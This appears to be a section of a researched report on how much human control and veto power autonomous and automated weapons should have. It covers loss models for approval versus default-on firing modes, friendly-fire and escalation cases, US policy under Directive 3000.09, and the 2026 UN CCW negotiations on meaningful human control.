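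If an interceptor can be recovered, launching and attacking can have different defaults. In the crowded airspace, suppose a late launch has a loss of 10 because it reduces the chance of stopping a real drone, and an unnecessary launch has a loss of 1 from fuel and wear. With the same values of p and s, the average loss is 0.2 if the system waits for approval to launch and 0.08 if it launches by default. The system should therefore launch by default, but still wait for approval to attack.

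Retracting an aircraft's speed brake when the pilots apply full thrust is a correction that a machine could safely make by default. In 1995, the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, received a warning that they were about to hit the ground. They applied full thrust but forgot to retract the speed brake, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, argues that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash, and finds it hard to imagine why a pilot would want full thrust and the speed brake together. In the model's terms, p was close to 1, and F was small because a pilot could extend the brake again.

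### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that operators behave alike in both modes, but they may not. Suppose p is 0.5 and M and F are both 100, so that the model rates the two modes equally. Suppose also that a crew in approval mode approves 90% of shots at real threats and 20% of shots at false targets, while the same crew in default-on mode vetoes 5% of shots at real threats and 40% of shots at false targets. The average loss per target is then 15 in approval mode and 32.5 in default-on mode. But if the crew gets used to approving and approves 90% of all shots, the loss in approval mode rises to 50, and default-on mode is better. Nobody has measured these rates for trained crews given the same tracks in both modes.

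An enemy can also change p. If a ship fires at anything that matches its rule, the enemy can send cheap drones that match it until the ship runs out of interceptors. Scharre calls this kind of exploitation "behavioral hacking". Hall considers autonomous systems easier to deceive than people because the systems lack the common sense to recognise false data. Approval mode is also predictable. An enemy who knows how long a crew needs for each missile can send more missiles than the crew has time to judge.

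Averages also hide the risk that identical systems will all make the same mistake. Suppose a military has 50 launchers, and each has a 1% chance of a wrong engagement on a given day, for an average of one wrong engagement every two days. If the errors are independent, five or more launchers will make one on the same day only about once in 7,000 days. If one software flaw causes all the errors, the average is the same, but all 50 launchers will make a wrong engagement on the same day about once in 100 days. Scharre thinks people are less prone to this, because thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. But training can make their errors more alike, as it did when the Army taught Patriot crews to trust the system.

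Finally, the model adds up all losses as if they were interchangeable. The law of war doesn't allow this, so a lower total doesn't make an otherwise unlawful attack acceptable.

### When wrong shots repeat

So far, F has been the loss from a single wrong engagement, but a system that makes one may make more before anyone stops it. According to Scharre, the possible damage depends on:

- how dangerous the weapon is and where it operates;
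- how long an operator takes to stop it after it starts to fail;
- how fast it engages targets;
- how much ammunition it carries;
- how large an area it can reach.

The number of wrong engagements is roughly their rate multiplied by the time needed to stop them, until the ammunition runs out. Suppose a faulty system engages one friendly aircraft every 5 seconds, and its operator needs 30 seconds to notice and stop it. The system will make about six wrong engagements, and if F is 200 for each, the total loss is about 1,200. A limit of two engagements before the operator must confirm would reduce the loss to 400, even if the operator reacted no faster.

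Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars, supposing that all mistake friendly radars for enemy ones because of the same fault. HARM is a missile that a pilot fires at a known or likely radar. It flies for about four and a half minutes, so it has little time to find a wrong target. Harpy is a loitering munition that can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it is more likely to find a wrong target, but it can destroy only one. The other two are hypothetical drones with several missiles each. One needs a person's approval for each target, so the operator can refuse the next shot after seeing the first mistake. The other attacks without approval and could keep hitting friendly radars until it ran out of missiles.

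Approval mode limits repeated errors only if the operator recognises the first one. The Gettysburg's crew did not, and fired at a second friendly jet after hitting the first. Default-on mode can also be fairly safe if the system fires slowly or someone can switch it off quickly.

Scharre credits human involvement with keeping the Patriot accidents from becoming mass shootdowns of friendly aircraft. He says people were in the loop for both accidents, which is hard to reconcile with Hawley's account that a launcher fired automatically at the F/A-18. The commanders' orders restricting fire may be what prevented more shootdowns. These orders limited when a faulty system could fire and didn't depend on an operator recognising a bad track within seconds.

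### When two automatic systems face each other

The danger of repeated errors grows if one system's response triggers another's. Suppose two rival warships are close together during a crisis, and one launches a drone.

1. The drone turns towards the second ship.
2. The second ship's system aims a radar at the drone in case it has to fire.
3. The first ship's system classes this as preparation for an attack and fires a missile at the radar.
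4. The second ship's system intercepts the missile and fires back at the first ship.

Each system has followed its rules, though neither captain has decided to attack. When the second ship detects the missile, the threat is real and p is close to 1, so intercepting it by default makes sense. Defaults that let the ships fire at each other are more dangerous. An interceptor that can hit only missiles in flight does not threaten the other ship, so automatic interception is less likely than automatic return fire to keep the exchange going.

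Escalation can also start with a correctly identified target. Scharre considers an armed, fully autonomous drone patrolling a disputed area before fighting has begun. If it attacks a real enemy radar, it may start a war that nobody intended, even if its software worked perfectly. In the model, this would be a false engagement with a very high F.

Scharre compares this danger to the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% in minutes. US regulators concluded that one automated program had sold in 20 minutes a volume that would normally take hours to sell, and that high-speed trading programs then drove prices down further. Some researchers dispute how much each factor contributed. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London trader with using algorithms to manipulate the market.

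Exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, and on one day in August 2015 they did so more than 1,000 times. Nobody has the authority to halt a war in this way, so Scharre worries about a "flash war". The comparison is suggestive but limited, because trading programs can respond to each other almost instantly, while missiles take time to arrive and ships carry a limited number. The nearest case to such an exchange in the Patriot record is the F-16 that fired at a battery after the battery's radar locked onto it, but the pilot made that decision.

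A person may prevent a response to a false alarm by asking whether the reported attack makes sense. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve far more, so he reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm. Petrov judged the likelihood of an attack using information that the system had no way to weigh. His decision doesn't show that people usually get this right, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning.

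The risk is greatest where a response could threaten nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* warns that small or stealthy autonomous weapons could make surprise attacks easier and put nuclear weapons or their command systems at risk. A country that feared losing them might have reason to respond sooner, leaving less time to check whether the attack was real.

### Varying human involvement by target

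A single default for every target often works poorly, because p, M and F can change within minutes. Inagaki argues that designers should ask "who does what and when", rather than assign each task permanently to a person or a machine. Airline pilots, for example, usually steer and control altitude themselves during takeoff, hand both tasks to the automation while cruising and may take one back for the descent.

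The difficult question is who decides when to switch. The operator may not have time to decide during an attack. If the computer decides, it can take over the decision to fire when the operator is busiest, which may conflict with the principle that a person should have final authority. Inagaki thinks this problem needs mathematical models and experiments, because general principles can't settle it.

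*Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* reports one such experiment, in which automation changed its level of help during a realistic naval command simulation. Efficiency rose by 60%, but only eight naval officers took part, and the gain doesn't show that a crew would fire at fewer false targets.

For artillery and other attacks on surface targets, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, propose a controller that sets human involvement separately for each target. It considers how confident the AI is in its identification and how much risk the commander is willing to accept. The controller then chooses one of three levels:

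- **Maximum:** a person checks the AI's work at every stage.
- **Moderate:** a person checks it only if the AI's confidence or the estimated risk of unintended harm fails to meet a strict standard.
- **Minimum:** the AI completes every stage except the final authorisation.

The controller uses fuzzy logic, which lets a value belong partly to two categories. On a scale from 0 to 100, a risk tolerance of 33 counts as half low and half moderate, while an AI confidence of 66 counts as half moderate and half high. This gives four combinations, each with a weight of a quarter. A rule assigns each combination a level of involvement, scored as 0 for minimum, 0.5 for moderate or 1 for maximum. The controller then averages the four scores. An average below 0.25 means minimum involvement, and one above 0.75 means maximum. Each rule's weight changes gradually as a value moves between categories, although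 the final choice still has cut-offs.

At all three levels, a person has to authorise the fire mission. The controller can let the earlier stages proceed by default, but it keeps the shot in approval mode. Lowrance and his co-authors expect thousands of targets a day in a major war, and suggest dividing the final decisions among several officers to avoid a bottleneck. If 2,000 targets arrived evenly over a day and each took two minutes to authorise, three officers would have to be on duty at all times, which would take nine officers working eight-hour shifts. A sudden rush would require more officers or cause longer waits.

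The design has not been tested, and it relies heavily on the AI's confidence. Lowrance and his co-authors acknowledge that software trained on summer pictures of exposed vehicles may make mistakes with partly hidden ones in winter. The AI may not report lower confidence when this happens. Scharre cites a study in which software was more than 99.6% confident that images resembling static or wavy lines showed animals or other objects. Asking for human checks only when confidence is low would miss such errors. It would be safer to also have a person check a random selection of high-confidence targets and every target where a mistake would be especially serious.

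### Limiting what the system may do by default

Limits on area, duration and the number of shots can make default-on mode safer without giving the operator more time. Suppose friendly aircraft pass a ship at a steady rate all day, coming equally from every direction. A system that may fire by default only within a 60-degree sector for one hour will encounter 1/144 as many of them as one that covers every direction all day. The ship loses little protection if attacks are likely only in that sector and at that time, but an enemy who learns the limits can attack from another direction or wait until the hour ends.

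A limit on how many shots a ship may fire before an operator has to renew permission should allow for the largest attack that the commander considers likely. If the limit is two shots and six missiles arrive together, the ship may have no permission to fire at the last four. Firing two interceptors at each of the six missiles would require a limit of twelve shots.

Limits are especially important if a weapon may lose contact with its operator. Without a link, the operator can't respond to any target, so s_h and s_f are both 1 and again cancel out. The better default may stay the same, but nobody can recall a wrong shot or stop the next one. Scharre describes a compromise in which an uncrewed vehicle that has lost its link attacks only targets a person has already approved, but may use limited force to defend itself.

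Slow threats rarely justify letting a weapon fire by default. Scharre argues that people on foot move slowly enough that the time needed to approve a shot makes little difference. An automatic gun aimed at people therefore gains little from firing by default, while any mistake could kill a civilian.

The table applies these points to four kinds of response. The limits are examples, and a commander would need to adjust them to the traffic and the threat.

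| Response | Example | Suggested default | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and irreversible | Close-in gun firing at missiles | Default-on if threats are likely and friendly aircraft are few, otherwise approval | Sector facing the threat; period of expected attack; enough shots for the largest likely raid |
| Fast and reversible | Launching a recoverable interceptor | Default-on for the launch, approval for the attack | Away from civilian air routes; return before fuel runs low; a set number in the air |
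| Slow and irreversible | Artillery, or a gun aimed at people | Approval | Only the area a person has checked; approval expires if the situation changes; a set number of rounds |
| Slow and reversible | Moving a launcher or assigning it a target | Default-on, with notice to the operator | Agreed positions; assignment expires unless renewed; no shots |

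## What law and policy require of an override

A commander who lets a weapon fire by default must still obey the law of war. No treaty requires a weapon to have a veto button. The law regulates attacks rather than weapon controls, so an override matters legally only when it is needed to keep an attack lawful. National policies address operators in more detail, and governments have discussed for over a decade whether a treaty should do so too.

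### Rules that already apply

Anyone who attacks must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm disproportionate to the military gain, and take feasible precautions to protect civilians. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) explains that these rules apply to autonomous weapons even though no treaty deals specifically with such weapons.

The legal rules on attacks also apply to defensive fire. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, defines attacks as acts of violence against an adversary, whether in offence or defence, so firing a ship's interceptor counts as an attack. An incoming missile is an easy case because it is plainly a military target with nobody aboard, so the main legal question is what else the interceptor or its debris might hit. Artillery fire is a harder case because someone has to judge who is near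 the target.

The chair of the UN talks on these weapons told Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, that the law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. An operator with ten seconds to stop a shot cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage from scratch. People therefore have to do most of their legal thinking earlier, when they write the system's rules and decide where to switch it on.

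These rules protect civilians but do little for friendly pilots. The airliners shot down in 1988, 2014 and 2020 were civilian objects, while the loss of the Tornado and the F/A-18 in 2003 was mainly a matter of training, equipment and policy.

Article 36 of the same protocol requires states to review new weapons, as Stop Killer Robots (2026), the coalition campaigning for a treaty, pointed out to the UN group. The review must determine whether international law would prohibit using the weapon in some or all circumstances. For a default-on weapon, the answer may depend on where it operates. Reviewers could find it lawful for a gun to fire by default when defending a ship on the open sea, but not beside a busy airport.

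Software updates make such reviews harder. Without changing any hardware, an update could give a gun that used to wait for approval a mode that fires unless the operator stops it. A reviewer who had examined only the approval mode would have had no reason to check how quickly an operator could stop a wrong shot. States have not settled when a modified weapon needs a new review. France and the United States both listed this among the questions that still need work, according to a machine-made transcript of a September 2026 meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

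### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Article 57(2)(b) of the protocol comes closest to requiring an override. It requires an attack to stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. It does not specify who must stop the attack.

Suppose a ship's system launches an interceptor at an airliner, and the operator recognises the mistake eight seconds before impact. The operator must use the interceptor's destruct command if it has one. If it doesn't, the duty can be interpreted in several ways.

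The narrowest reading is that the duty binds only people who can still act. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it stated that the duty extends only to those with the authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. This fits the way armies already fight, since nobody can recall a rifle bullet or an ordinary shell, and both are lawful. In the earlier example of six guns, the observer who saw a family beside the target had to call off the fourth volley but could do nothing about the 18 shells already in the air.

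A stricter reading starts with the choice of weapon. The same article requires those who plan an attack to take all feasible precautions in choosing how to carry it out. If two interceptors would protect the ship equally well but an operator can recall only one of them, the commander may have to use that one near a civilian air route. In that case the law would require an override, although no treaty mentions one. The word "feasible" limits this argument, because a recallable interceptor that is too slow to stop the missile is not a real alternative.

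The article may also allow a machine to cancel an attack, since it requires the attack to stop without specifying that a person must stop it. Many defensive systems already drop a planned shot when a track no longer matches their rules. But a system can cancel only for reasons it can detect. If it has classed an airliner as a missile, the error may never become "apparent" to it, while a person with a flight schedule would see the problem at once. Software that tests speed and altitude also cannot judge whether civilian harm would be excessive.

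How long the duty to cancel an attack lasts depends on what counts as one attack. If each engagement is a separate attack, the duty may last only a few seconds. If the attack covers the whole period for which a commander has activated the weapon, the duty lasts for hours, and someone has to be able to switch the weapon off throughout. The longer period makes more sense for a drone that searches an area for targets than for a gun that fires only at incoming missiles.

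The narrow reading is the easiest to reconcile with the lawful use of ordinary shells. The stricter reading could still hold alongside it, because it concerns an earlier decision. Under either reading, a commander cannot escape responsibility by leaving the console unattended, because the protocol also requires constant care to spare civilians.

The United States has signed the protocol but never ratified it. Its forces follow customary law and their own policies, which cover operators more fully than the protocol does.

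### What the US directive requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls the word flexible, because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

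The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator, a rule the Pentagon kept from the 2012 version. The directive sets no standard number of seconds or kilometres, so the limits for a ship's gun can be very different from those for a drone.

The directive requires the operator's display to make clear which actions the operator needs to take and which the system will take by itself. The display must also show the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Meeting this standard would make it harder to mistake default-on mode for approval mode. However, the directive sets no minimum veto window, so a system could have a clear display and a working stop button and still leave the operator 1.6 seconds for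 each missile.

The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, says it was left out deliberately and calls the common belief that the directive requires a human in the loop a myth. He worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive in 2023, and he co-wrote the earlier paper on loop terms with Scharre.

In Horowitz's Phalanx example, a commander authorises the system's use to protect the ship, and an operator switches it to automatic mode when there are too many threats for a person to handle. He counts both decisions as human judgment, even though nobody approves the individual shots. He also describes a future air-to-air missile that would find its own target after launch, with no way for anyone to overrule it. He thinks this could also meet the standard for human judgment, because one person would have authorised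 the use of force and another would have launched the missile.

His missile example is harder to reconcile with another part of the directive. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". A missile that nobody can contact doesn't seem to allow this. The principle might apply to the whole stock of missiles, so that the military could stop launching them after one showed unintended behavior. That would limit repeated errors but would not prevent harm from the first missile.

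### Which weapons skip the senior review

Before developing some autonomous weapons, a military service needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding them, it needs a second approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The requirement covers weapons that have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, so a service cannot avoid it by promising to rarely use the mode that acts unless an operator stops it.

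The main exemption covers the kind of defence that most of these systems provide. To qualify, a weapon must:

- be operator-supervised;
- select and engage only materiel, meaning military equipment;
- provide local defence against time-critical attacks or ones meant to overwhelm the defence;
- protect either an installation with personnel or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board.

The 2023 text allows a weapon to defend people over a network, so it doesn't have to be next to them. The operator may be farther from the weapon than the crews of older systems were, and may have no way to disable it by hand. The exemption could still put people at risk, because a crewed aircraft is equipment and the word "materiel" does not obviously exclude one.

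The Pentagon has said little about which weapons have gone through senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The table below is therefore an interpretation of the directive's wording and assumes that an operator can stop each weapon.

| Default-on weapon | Senior review needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gun on a crewed ship, firing at missiles | No | Local defence of a crewed platform |
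| Gun protecting an uncrewed boat from drones | No | A separate exemption, which does not require the attack to be time-critical |
| Jammer used against drones | Probably not | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |
| Sentry gun firing at people | Yes | People are not materiel |
| Rocket launcher firing at enemy artillery | Probably | It attacks the source of the fire and does not intercept anything |

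Exempt weapons still need testing, trained operators and a legal review. But the exemption, unlike the general rule on human judgment, gives developers a reason to include an override. If engineers removed the override from a ship's gun, the gun would no longer be operator-supervised, and its makers would need senior approval. They might still get it, because the directive doesn't ban any type of autonomous weapon.

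According to Just Security, a natural reading of the directive is that the US military does not currently authorise fully autonomous weapons for offensive use. Horowitz's account is compatible with this reading if officials could approve such a weapon but haven't yet. Just Security found no reports that the military had deployed one, but it also found no official denial.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for an urgent military need. A law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver. An earlier law requires annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These reports could show how often officials use the process, but they do not have to include how often operators stop a mistaken shot.

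US allies use similarly open-ended phrases. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, British policy calls for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Neither phrase establishes whether an operator must be able to stop a weapon once it has started to engage.

### The order to rewrite the directive

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), dated 5 June 2026, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. It also ordered the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster.

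A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, objected in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) quotes the memorandum's aim of "eliminat[ing] unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and questions whether 90 days is enough to analyse the risks. He warns that weaker testing or less human judgment could lead to attacks on US troops, allies or civilians in countries that host US bases.

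Gallego also fears that enemies could cause such accidents deliberately. An enemy might learn what makes a default-on weapon fire and trick it into hitting civilians near a US base, and the host country might then close the base or its airspace. The enemy would gain more from this political damage than from the attack itself. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June on whether the Pentagon had assessed this danger, how it would prevent friendly fire, and whether its new autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm.

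The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a revised directive. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2 December 2026) does not mention one, but this is weak evidence that none exists because the report is about the timetable for a new command. The law gives the defense secretary 30 days to notify Congress's defense committees of any change to the directive and explain the reasons for it, so the committees may learn of a revision before the public does.

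Two changes to the Pentagon's directive would matter most for overrides. The Pentagon could widen the exemption from senior review to include attacks on surface targets, which would make it easier to field artillery that fires unless an operator stops it. It could also drop the requirement that an operator supervise exempt weapons, which would remove the directive's strongest incentive to build an override.

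### The dispute with Anthropic

The directive's definitions also came up in a February 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. According to Just Security, the two disagreed over the use of Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons, among other topics. The directive counts a supervised missile defence as an autonomous weapon, while the Congressional Research Service puts it in a separate category. A supplier that refused to support "fully autonomous weapons" might or might not be refusing to support a ship's automatic defences, depending on whose definition it used. An agreement could avoid this confusion by naming the functions it allows, such as firing at incoming missiles while an operator can intervene.

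### What the UN group agreed

Governments discuss these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its existing protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a few of them can block a new rule. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) reports that Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing treaty negotiations at the December 2021 review conference.

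From 2024 to 2026, government delegates in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) drafted "elements of an instrument", rules that could later go into a treaty or a non-binding document. The group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) says that such weapons "may only be used in accordance with IHL" (international humanitarian law, or the law of war). It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes sharp disagreement in March 2026, when several states wanted to make this phrase binding throughout a weapon's life.

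Paragraph 36 of a later draft was more specific. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists its main parts:

- a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess whether the weapon complies with the law;
- limits on the type of target, the time, the area, the scale and the number of engagements;
- assurance that only a human can change the weapon's targets and mission;
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

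The last item would have come close to requiring an override, but deactivating a weapon doesn't necessarily stop an engagement. A crew could switch off a launcher while its interceptor was still flying towards an airliner. The Aegis launcher key might satisfy the requirement, even though it cannot block an individual shot. Human Rights Watch's summary also doesn't mention how quickly the control must work.

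The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after late changes. Two days later the text was not yet public, according to an AFP report in The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The following week, Austria complained that the group had deleted important paragraphs, and Panama regretted the loss of some guidance on applying human control in practice. France said the missing elements included limits on a system changing its own mission parameters, so the third item in the list above appears to have been removed. The chair said the report still specifies how people exercise control, but these statements do not make clear whether it still includes the ability to deactivate the weapon.

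The wording of the main requirement changed as well, to "control and human judgment". Read literally, this might allow a machine to exercise the control. In a United Nations transcript, Greece said it preferred the earlier wording but could accept the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Italy added that humans can do so directly or indirectly. If "indirectly" covers writing a system's rules and choosing when to activate it, a weapon that fires unless stopped could meet the requirement even if nobody had time to veto a shot.

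Türkiye said, according to another United Nations transcript, that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct control over a weapon. Governments could therefore all accept the report and still disagree about whether a particular weapon needs an override.

### What the Red Cross wants to ban

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants a binding treaty with stronger limits. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports the draft's ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and proposes two additions.

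One proposal would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk to civilians, or to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Georgia Haines, one of its legal advisers, says in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* that the technology cannot detect the signals that show a person has stopped fighting. The ICRC also worries that police forces, armed groups and criminals could acquire these weapons.

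The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. Other objects can become military targets temporarily. For example, a civilian bus may be a target while it carries soldiers, but not after they get off. A weapon that selected the bus using outdated information could hit civilians. A missile, by contrast, remains a military object throughout its flight.

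Most of the defensive systems described so far would fit within these limits. Phalanx and Trophy fire at weapons, not people. A counter-drone gun would be allowed to shoot at military drones by default, but not at soldiers on foot. Artillery is less clear because an enemy rocket launcher, though a military objective by nature, may have driven away before the shells land.

The ICRC's proposals therefore rely more on restricting targets than on giving operators time to intervene. In an engagement that lasts half a second, such restrictions would protect civilians better than a stop button. But even a strict limit works only if the system identifies targets correctly. A rule that allowed firing only at missiles would not have saved Flight 752 if the system had classed the airliner as a missile.

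### Who wants a treaty

Russia told the September meeting that existing law already covers these weapons, that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. It also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. The United States similarly argued in a 2018 paper, cited by the Congressional Research Service, that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian casualties. This is plausible for some weapons, but accurate targeting can also be used in approval mode.

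The United States welcomed the group's report but wanted more discussion of how existing law applies. During the November conference, NPR reported in a story carried by WGCU that the United States was proposing to spend five years on non-binding guidelines and was set to oppose binding rules, as were Russia and Israel. Horowitz says US officials have also consistently rejected the phrase "meaningful human control" because it implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons receive.

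Many other states want a treaty, though counts of them measure different things. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the group's text, 66 of them parties to the CCW. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reported that around 100 states favoured binding rules within a fairly short time. The largest figure, 163, counts states that supported a UN General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument, which a state could support without promising to sign a binding treaty.

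According to the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice*, France favours a two-tier treaty that would ban weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate partially autonomous ones. A default-on weapon with a responsible commander and a working override would presumably be regulated. The tier is less obvious for a weapon with an override that its operator never has time to use.

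### The November 2026 review conference

The CCW parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 but did not reach consensus on either of two proposals. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol.

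The parties gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop". The group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

A News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The outcome goes further than that of the 2021 conference, which only asked the group to consider proposals over ten days of meetings. But decisions still require consensus, so any state that opposes binding rules can block them again in 2028.

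States that lose patience with the CCW could write a treaty outside it, as others did to ban anti-personnel landmines. They would not need consensus and could include a precise rule on overrides, such as a minimum time for an operator to act. But the treaty would bind only the states that joined it. The United States, Russia and Israel, which make Aegis, Patriot, Tor, Trophy and Iron Dome, would probably stay out.

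## Whether a power to veto is meaningful human control

A rule on overrides has to specify how much an operator must be able to do before an override counts as human control. This standard is usually called "meaningful human control". Campaigners, diplomats, philosophers and officers all use the phrase, but they disagree about whether an operator with ten seconds to press a stop button meets the standard.

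### Where the phrase came from

Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that shares its name with the treaty rule on reviewing new weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper on British policy. The government had promised that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". This promise was hard to test because even a person who switches on a weapon and walks away has exercised some control over it. Adding the word "meaningful" raised the question of how much control is enough.

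Article 36 deliberately left the answer open. According to Bode and Watts, it wanted to create "a space for discussion and negotiation". In 2016, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, writing for the organisation, ruled out both a machine applying force without any human control and a person pressing a fire button in response to a computer's prompt, without "cognitive clarity or awareness".

The vagueness of "meaningful human control" helped the phrase spread because governments could not agree on which weapons were autonomous. Britain reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that understand "higher-level intent and direction", which no existing weapon does, so by its definition there was nothing yet to regulate. States that disagreed about definitions could still agree that people should control weapons, and no government wanted to argue that this control need not be meaningful.

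The drawback of the phrase "meaningful human control" is that each side of the debate can read its own view into it. In 2020, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote that Phalanx and Iron Dome seem to function "within the bounds of meaningful human control", partly because a person can override them. A year later, Bode and Watts concluded that human control over such systems had in some situations become meaningless.

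### The argument against nominal vetoes

The case against treating a stop button as control has four steps:

1. To control a weapon, a person must be able to prevent it from making a wrongful attack.
2. To prevent one, the person needs time to act, information showing that the attack is wrong, and authority to stop it.
3. An operator with a short veto window often lacks at least one of these.
4. Such an operator has a veto in name only, and therefore does not control the weapon.

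The first step seems too strict if it requires the ability to stop an attack after firing, because a gun crew controls its fire but can't recall a shell. It is more plausible if the ability only has to exist at some time before the point of no return. But a commander who could have left default-on mode off also had that ability, and leaving it off would have stopped the right engagements along with the wrong ones. Similarly, a driver can avoid every crash by never driving, but that doesn't show the driver can control the car on ice. Control over wrongful attacks therefore requires some way to distinguish them from other attacks, such as a reliable rule or a well-informed operator.

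In the second step, a lack of authority is the easiest problem to overlook. An operator may be allowed to stop the system but work for an organisation that trains crews to trust it and will question an operator who switches it off. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, warns that operators who cannot keep up with a fast system may hold back from intervening, even when things seem to be going badly, to avoid blame.

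Time, information and authority may not be enough for meaningful human control, because the operator also has to be paying attention. In Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment, participants with a veto had all three, but some still let the computer destroy the wrong target.

The third step holds for vehicle protection systems, many close-in guns and defence against raids by several missiles at once. It is weaker for defence against a single slow missile or for an artillery mission that takes minutes to prepare, although operators may still lack information in those cases.

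A short window is also a problem in approval mode. Bode and Watts argue that when a system works at machine speed, the requirement for approval can become a time-restricted veto in practice. They have a point about the quality of the decision, since an operator with four seconds to approve a shot knows no more than one with four seconds to veto it. But if the operator does nothing, the system fires only in veto mode.

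The other steps do not fully justify the fourth. An operator without a usable veto does not control that engagement, but somebody else may have controlled it by writing the rule or switching on the mode. A veto that comes too late to stop the first shot can still stop the second.

### How much control different accounts require

The roboticist Noel Sharkey ranks human control in five levels, which Bode and Watts adapt for their study. At the highest level, a person deliberates about a specific target before starting any attack, and at the lowest, a program attacks without human involvement. Approval mode is third from the top, and default-on mode, which gives a person limited time to veto, is fourth. Sharkey objects that a short veto period leaves no time for doubt and encourages people to accept the machine's choice. Default-on mode is also hard to reconcile with the presumption in the law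 of war that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian, because the attack goes ahead if the operator is still undecided when the time runs out. Sharkey is more accepting of defences that a person monitors and that react only to military objects, such as incoming missiles, in uncluttered surroundings.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre set out a less demanding standard in a 2015 primer on meaningful human control. Under it, people should make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, and know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to judge whether the attack is lawful. Developers should have tested the weapon, and its users should be properly trained. They compare this with how people use existing weapons, because a standard that soldiers have almost never met would do little to show what is new. A commander who switches on a ship's gun could meet their conditions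 even if nobody has time to veto any of its shots. The Patriot units of 2003 would have had difficulty meeting the condition on training.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) propose two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires that a system's behaviour respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Tracing requires that its actions be traceable to at least one person who understands its capabilities and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

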